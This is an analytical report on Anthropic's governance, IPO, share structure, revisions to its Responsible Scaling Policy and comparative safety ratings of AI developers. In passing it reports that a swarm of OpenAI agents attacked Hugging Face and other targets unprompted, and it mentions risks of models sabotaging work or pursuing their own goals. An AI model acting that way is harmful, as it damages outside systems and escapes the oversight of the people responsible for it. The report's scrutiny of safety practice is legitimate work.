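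Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in ten years without Anthropic and in eight years with it, because another well-funded competitor makes everyone hurry. AI would be coming anyway, the safety research would be useful and rivals would improve a little, but the world would have two fewer years to prepare. The argument also needs the premise that the developer's good influence outweighs any speed it adds.

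This reasoning also depends on the developer staying careful once it has customers and shareholders. Altman had used similar reasoning in 2015, when he told Elon Musk that someone other than Google should build AI first. Within about five years, Anthropic's founders concluded that OpenAI had not stayed careful, so they could hardly ask people to assume their own good character.

### From Tallinn to the stock market

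People who worried about AI funded Anthropic for its first two years. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind in 2011, led Anthropic's first round of $124 million in May 2021. The next large backer was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud. *Anthropic's S-1*, a guide from the private-share marketplace Augment, puts FTX's stake at roughly 8%. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake to institutions in 2024. The largest sale raised $884 million.

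Amazon and Google supplied much of the money after that, and they also sell Anthropic much of its computing power. Augment puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, some of it dependent on milestones. Rijo (2026) reviewed the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted, and Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. Broadcom, a chip company, will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the chips it leases to Anthropic. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt.

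Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to NPR, it raised $81.3 billion from the public offering, at $83 a share, and another $26 billion through a private placement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) gives a higher total because Anthropic ultimately sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, worth about $93.5 billion. That is 15% more than NPR's figure for the public offering, and 15% is the usual size of the option that lets underwriters buy extra shares.

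The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports a first-day closing price of $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. By the end of the month, according to Nolan, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

### Who votes on what

Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The prospectus for its listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must also consider the interests of people the company affects.

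This status mostly gives directors permission to weigh other concerns against shareholders' financial interests. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the point with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price. But they have wide leeway in how they balance the two, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for getting it wrong.

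Anthropic acknowledged this weakness in explaining why it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It wrote that public benefit status allowed directors to consider the public's interests but did not make them accountable to the public. The trust was meant to provide that accountability by choosing most of the directors. Trustees serve one-year terms, choose their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic.

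*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, which divide votes and money as follows.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
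| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The founders' holding company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' Class F share gives them extra votes, which they did not have before 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic cannot dilute the share by issuing more stock, and the founders keep its votes however many of their other shares they give away. If most of them can't agree how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. It expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the holding company. Dario Amodei also has irrevocable rights to vote the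 shares held by two charities, according to Rijo.

The trust has no expiry date, but it can be dissolved. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could do this, according to a Harvard paper discussed in Fortune (2026). Dissolving it now takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights, NPR reports. Outside investors can therefore no longer end the trust by themselves, and any founder can block its dissolution.

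### How a delay could play out

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that would earn billions of dollars a quarter. The four directors chosen by the trust want three more months of testing, but the founders, most of the staff and the investors think the model is ready.

**Management decides first.** Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has revised several times, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment and release plan are adequate. The trust normally has no part in this, but both the board and the trust must approve if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risks other developers already pose. In this example, Dario Amodei thinks the model is safe in itself, so he signs off.

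**The board can overrule the chief executive.** Its four trust-appointed directors could outvote the other three and order a delay. If management ignored them, they could dismiss him. Only the trust, not the founders, can remove these four directors.

This works only when all four trust-appointed seats are filled, and recently one was empty. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, giving trust-appointed directors a majority. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him in early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors on each side. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so if this dispute had come up that summer, Amodei could have cast the deciding vote for his own release.

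**Investors can pressure the company but don't have enough votes to control it.** Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, and the public holds a minority of the general vote. But the share price would probably fall, and Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, told NPR that investors would then have reasons to pressure the company. A missed revenue target could also delay some of Google's funding while the interest on Broadcom's notes kept growing.

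The three-month wait should not endanger Anthropic. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it could not go without new revenue for years.

**Staff can threaten to leave.** Such a threat brought Altman back to OpenAI within five days in 2023. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity. That averages about $44 million each if the total excludes the founders' shares, though early employees must own far more than recent ones. Employees who joined a rival would lose their Class E stock, but it has no financial value, so losing it would deter few of them.

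**The founders and staff can try to dissolve the trust.** Tallarita imagined almost exactly this dispute, in which the board wants to hold off "for a couple of months to do extra tests". He said the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". All seven founders would have to agree, so any one of them, such as Olah, could block this.

They would also need the shareholder majority. If the founders' 50.1% counted towards it, they would need nobody else. But Tallarita and Mowshowitz both describe the founders as acting with the employees, which suggests that the 50.1% doesn't count. Founders and staff together own at most about a quarter of the company, so they would probably need votes from other investors or the extra votes attached to Class E. The investors in this example also want the release, so the founders should get the votes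 they need.

If the trust lost, the founders could presumably elect the whole board with their share, and the new directors could release the model. But a listed company usually needs weeks to call and hold a shareholder vote, so the trust's directors might finish much of their testing before they lost their seats, unless the threat of removal alone made them back down.

### Does the structure protect the mission?

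Anthropic's trust looks strong compared with the arrangements at DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepMind's founders never got legal independence from Google. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and other shareholders can remove that board's members. Anthropic's trustees have no seats on its board, and shareholders can't remove the directors the trustees pick. A hostile buyer couldn't take over by buying shares on the market, and a fund manager who wanted faster releases would have to persuade the founders.

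Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth $20 billion at the offering price, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the combined pledge at $112 billion. Anthropic itself has put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. At the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe, and said the company would not give in to business or political pressure.

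The pledges are a weaker safeguard than they look. A founder who kept a fifth of the shares would still have about $4 billion. Hoping to give the other $16 billion to charity is also a strong reason to want a high share price, and a more respectable one than greed. Mowshowitz also found the prospectus less firm than Amodei's speech. He reads it to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

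A more serious objection is that the structure protects the founders' judgement better than it protects the mission. Outside investors have little power over the founders, which helps if they are more cautious than the market. If the founders are too eager, the trust is the main internal check, and the founders can remove the trust with enough help from shareholders who would profit. The trust is also slow to use its powers, judging by the seat it left empty for at least four months before the listing.

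Outsiders could do little to defend the trust. According to Sharma, an ordinary shareholder or group could sue to enforce the trust agreement only after holding at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year, and would have to keep them throughout the case. At Anthropic's size, that stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but the last two could be the trust's opponents.

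The trustees may not be the right people to judge a technical dispute, either. Four of the five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. Their reputations should make them harder to pressure, but none has made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, who had spent years on alignment, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

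The trust will matter more when the founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that once the Class F share expires, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This makes a takeover even harder. The trust would then be the strongest power in the company. But if AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects, Anthropic will make its most dangerous decisions about releasing models while most of the founders are still there.

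## Has Anthropic kept its safety commitments?

Anthropic has mostly followed the version of its written safety policy in force at the time. But it has rewritten that policy repeatedly, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise many of its supporters cared about most, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It has also made some sacrifices that no written promise required. Several of the "commitments" people argue about were private assurances or statements of intent, so the wording of each matters.

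### Holding Claude back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It could have launched the first popular chatbot, but it kept Claude mainly for safety research and released it in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published that month, says the company had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

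Anthropic hadn't promised to wait, but the decision is still good evidence that its leaders sincerely didn't want to start a race. But waiting looks more expensive now than it did in mid-2022, when nobody at Anthropic could have known how much the first good chatbot would be worth. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. The wait also delayed the race only briefly, since ChatGPT set it off within months.

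### The assurance about the frontier

Anthropic never published a promise to stay behind the frontier. *Core Views on AI Safety* comes closest, saying that Anthropic generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", but this set no limit on what the company would build or sell.

Several people say they heard something stronger in private. Mowshowitz collects their accounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and says he had the same impression. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, recalls that in 2022 employees told him "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier" as a reason to worry less. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, also believed there had been a promise. He raised it with many employees, who disputed that Anthropic had broken it. He concedes that the evidence is mostly private.

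An Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, partly backs them up. Asked whether the company had used its safety policy to recruit people worried about AI, he replied that "non-frontier-pushing rhetoric" had been a significantly bigger factor. By his account, then, Anthropic did talk about not pushing the frontier, and this influenced where people chose to work.

But TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic was telling investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. Anthropic also told them that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

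Claude 3 cast doubt on the assurance in March 2024. Anthropic advertised the largest version, Opus, as beating its rivals on most common benchmarks. Opus scored 50.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 35.7% for the original GPT-4. Defenders could still say that OpenAI had since improved GPT-4 and that Opus was only slightly ahead, but they can't defend Anthropic's later models that way. Mowshowitz considered Claude Opus 4.6 and the programming tool Claude Code "very clearly the frontier" by early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index that June.

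Anthropic as a company probably never made this commitment, but some of its staff conveyed it privately, and nobody has found a case of the company correcting them. If what they said counts as a commitment, Anthropic broke it. Dario Amodei now defends leading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

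### How the first Responsible Scaling Policy worked

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, was a real written commitment. Anthropic modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) covered the models of the day. ASL-3 was for more dangerous ones, such as a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The policy worked through if-then rules:

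1. Anthropic named a dangerous capability before any of its models had it.
2. It tested its models for that capability every three months. The tests were meant to give warning early, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale.
3. If a model reached the threshold, Anthropic had to put the next level's safeguards in place, both against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.
4. If it couldn't do so in time, it had to stop.

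The policy said Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could scale models faster than it could meet the policy's safety requirements. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, to be specified later.

Staff treated the policy as binding. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic alignment researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

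The text was looser than that, because Anthropic could always amend it and it contained an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, describes how the clause broadened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could consider doing so if any rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

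Anthropic's compliance in the first year was good, with small lapses that outsiders know about because the company reported them on its page of policy updates. It finished one round of tests three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area weren't designed to give the sixfold margin. Anthropic then lengthened the testing interval to six months.

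The first serious test of the if-then rules came in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. It couldn't show that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but it applied them as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out. However, Anthropic met the ASL-3 security standard partly by lowering it about a week earlier. The standard had never required protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and after the change it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

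A larger gap came to light in August 2026. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, but the filters are a central part of ASL-3, and the company failed to notice for most of a year that they weren't running everywhere.

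### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. It had called the earlier policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. The new version leaves out that language.

| | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or deployment | No duty to pause |
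| Stronger future safeguards | Required, unless rivals' conduct triggered the escape clause | Recommended for the whole industry; Anthropic adopts them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Levels specified in advance | Two beyond current capabilities | One |
| Protecting weights from state-level thieves | A future requirement | An industry recommendation |
| AI that automates AI research | From 2025, two thresholds, the lower one being a model that could replace an entry-level researcher | One threshold, a model that could double the pace of progress |
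| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Mostly on individual models | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |
| Plans | Standards for each level | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public, non-binding goals |

Version 3.0 also includes a new commitment: if a rival has more effective safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. This applies the idea of a "race to the top" to Anthropic itself.

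Anthropic removed the research threshold from its policy just as it was becoming harder to tell whether its models had crossed it. Under the old policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of that threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. It removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it hadn't simply avoided the work.

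Anthropic has since made four smaller revisions. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the research threshold means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for outside review of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

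Under the new system, Anthropic aimed to find weaknesses in its bioweapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic sets these goals and assesses its own work, and outsiders don't always agree with its assessments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked the section of the August Risk Report on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

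Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of the RSP, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This was just before it listed on the stock market, an inconvenient time to do so.

### Does a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic dropped the duty to pause mainly because it saw a collective action problem. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic would fall behind and lose, in the policy's words, its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

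Anthropic (2026) added more practical reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alarm governments and rivals into acting together, but it was hard to tell when a model had crossed one. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and those results were ambiguous too. By the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. The US government had also become more interested in competition than safety. Some of the safeguards at higher levels may be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND says its top standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible".

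The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive to convince itself that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger enormous costs.

All of this is a reasonable argument about 2026, but most of it was just as foreseeable in 2023, when rivals were already racing and nobody could defend model weights against a determined state. Habryka, who thinks Anthropic should stop scaling altogether, agrees that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and says the company should never have published it.

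The case for publishing it anyway is that others followed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so, and California, New York and Europe have written the idea into their rules. This is the best evidence for the race to the top. But Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's promises will now copy its retreat without adding the new reports.

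The two GovAI researchers disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. As they see it, Anthropic had three choices. It could keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because they never thought Anthropic would pause. But they point out that it could have made less demanding commitments, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve every model above a certain capability. Neither would make it lose the race, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why it left them out. They also think a company that blames the lack of regulation should push harder for regulation.

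Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to admit it wouldn't keep the promise, but objects that people had relied on it. They took jobs, stopped criticising the company or argued for voluntary rules over laws because they believed there was a point at which Anthropic would stop. Breaking a promise can be the right decision, but he thinks nobody should take the company's word in the same way again. He wants it to say "intending" instead of "committed".

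*responsible scaling policy v3* answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the post, led the rewrite of the policy and had not been at the company when it made the original promises. The original text did reserve that right, but Thomas, who thinks version 3.0 is the better policy, concedes that the first version and many employees' remarks made the promises sound far more ironclad than they were. He says this "reflected pretty poor judgement" and includes himself in the criticism. He also says that staff could read early discussion of something like the new approach in January 2025. So for about a year before the change, people inside Anthropic knew that the commitment to pause might be dropped, while outsiders were still reading that it was a commitment.

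I'd call the duty to pause a promise that Anthropic changed before it came due.

Nobody has shown that a model triggered Anthropic's commitment to pause while it was in force, so as far as is publicly known, the company never had to choose between pausing and breaking its own rules.

### Withholding Mythos

After version 3.0 appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that every AI company he could recall had gone back on its expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". His one exception was Demis Hassabis's choice of Google's ethics board over higher offers. Two of Anthropic's positions did hurt the company in 2026, but neither was the kind of promise he meant.

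In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them.

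The restriction lasted about two months in its original form. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. It still keeps a less restricted version, called Mythos, for approved organisations. Anthropic gave up perhaps two months of general sales of its best model while rivals were close behind. It also got a lot of publicity for having a model too dangerous to sell, which partly offsets the lost sales.

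The RSP didn't require any of this. Version 3.0 had removed the references to cyber operations two months earlier, and even the old policy had listed them only as something to keep under assessment. Anthropic's most visible act of restraint on a release therefore came from a decision its leaders made at the time.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came to a head in the same week as the release of version 3.0. The company had held a defence contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025 and had no objection to most military work. It wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused, saying that Anthropic's contracts had never covered either use.

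The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy tamper with military systems. The designation keeps a company's products out of defence work, including work by other contractors. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

In August a federal court in California found one of the two designations to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still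 stood in mid-November.

Here Anthropic kept to its stated limits when it could have dropped them and avoided months of litigation. That April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose. The refusal won Anthropic some admirers, and the company was growing fast enough to survive without the contract, but it could not have counted on either when it opposed its own government. Mowshowitz gives it credit even though he distrusts its promises. He sees more hope in a laboratory taking a particular stand today than in one promising to do so later.

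### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By September 2026, Amodei was arguing for something closer to what the old policy had promised. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. That July, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than a thousand employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, had asked the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI research.

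Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every frontier developer should act as if its own agents had carried out the July attacks.

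His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition between them makes this legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

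Only the first step binds Anthropic alone. Amodei committed the company to it immediately, and METR's staff have since begun work at Anthropic. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, recommended similar steps for the industry. The other two steps have produced less. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, but they have not announced a common limit. The United States and China have moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls well short of an agreement on pace.

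Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning fits poorly with the history of the RSP. Anthropic had a duty to pause in the years when, by his account, a pause would have achieved little, and it dropped that duty about six months before he decided that slowing down was urgent.

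On 30 November, Amodei announced steps Anthropic would take by itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, but the pause is recent, as Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November.

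Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, but has set only 14 days for Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the offer "very nearly makes me speechless". If, as he optimistically supposes, six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI, six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

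*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model to assess the proposals. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, which are very uncertain and assume that the waiting periods apply throughout the rapid phase of AI progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
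| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use what researchers learn in the meantime. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead while the field barely slows.

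The November essay does partly address GovAI's complaint about regulation. Amodei proposes a law that would let the government block dangerous models, including those used only internally, and says states should be free to go further in most areas. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill because it would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than nothing.

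In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. A six-week delay to one training run, while research continues, probably doesn't meet that condition. Anthropic now plans to start the run in January, and Amodei has said he will postpone it again if the safety and security work isn't good enough by then.

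## Do safety-motivated developers behave more safely than the others?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get better safety ratings than other developers and show outsiders more of their work. But the ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some of the most alarming incidents of 2026. Rivals copied some of Anthropic's safety practices, but usually in a weaker form and often as a government deadline approached.

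### What the ratings measure

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that organised the 2023 pause letter, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4 for an A, and averaged them within each domain and then across domains. The table shows the overall results and those for four of the domains.

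| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F | D |
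| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The three laboratories with safety-motivated origins average 2.3, and the other six average 0.75. Counting xAI as safety-motivated lowers the first average to 1.9. Money doesn't explain the whole gap, since Meta and xAI are well funded and still score far lower.

Differences in disclosure probably explain much of the gap. The institute relied mainly on public documents and a survey, and it concedes that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just hasn't described them. This is less of a problem in the "current harms" domain, because it includes outside tests of the models and documented incidents. Google DeepMind leads Z.ai and Alibaba by only a third of a grade in that domain, compared with more than a full grade overall, and both Chinese companies beat Meta. Anthropic still comes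 first. The overall ranking therefore probably reflects a real difference but exaggerates how far behind the companies that disclose less are.

"Existential safety" covers preparations for AI that matches or exceeds people, which the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic said worried them. All three laboratories get their worst grade in this category. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The reviewers also found that no company had run controlled trials of whether its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that outside testing of one OpenAI model finished only after staff had been using it widely.

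The institute isn't neutral. Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, led Anthropic's first funding round, and companies earn credit on one of the 37 indicators for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised. But the outside panel graded the companies, and a single indicator can't account for gaps this large.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) used a rubric to score sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept eight commitments they had signed. The Biden administration drew up the commitments in 2023, and they included testing models before release and protecting model weights. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each scored at least 60%, and the average across all sixteen companies was 53%.

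This study's scores depend even more directly on disclosure. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. A company with excellent security would also have got zero if it had disclosed nothing about it. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the commitments, which were vaguely worded and included no system for checking compliance.

Founders' motives seem to matter less here than in the index. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored above average, though none of them was founded out of fear of AI. The top six are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and large firms with policy staff and a reputation in Washington may score higher simply because they document more. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers never made the commitments, so they have no scores.

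The nonprofit SaferAI publishes another ranking, last updated in July 2026, which covers only companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own framework grades, so agreement between the two would prove little.

### Letting evaluators inside

Evaluators working inside a company can check things its public documents don't cover. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

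Six METR staff have had employee-like access at Anthropic since October. They have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it free use of their models (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

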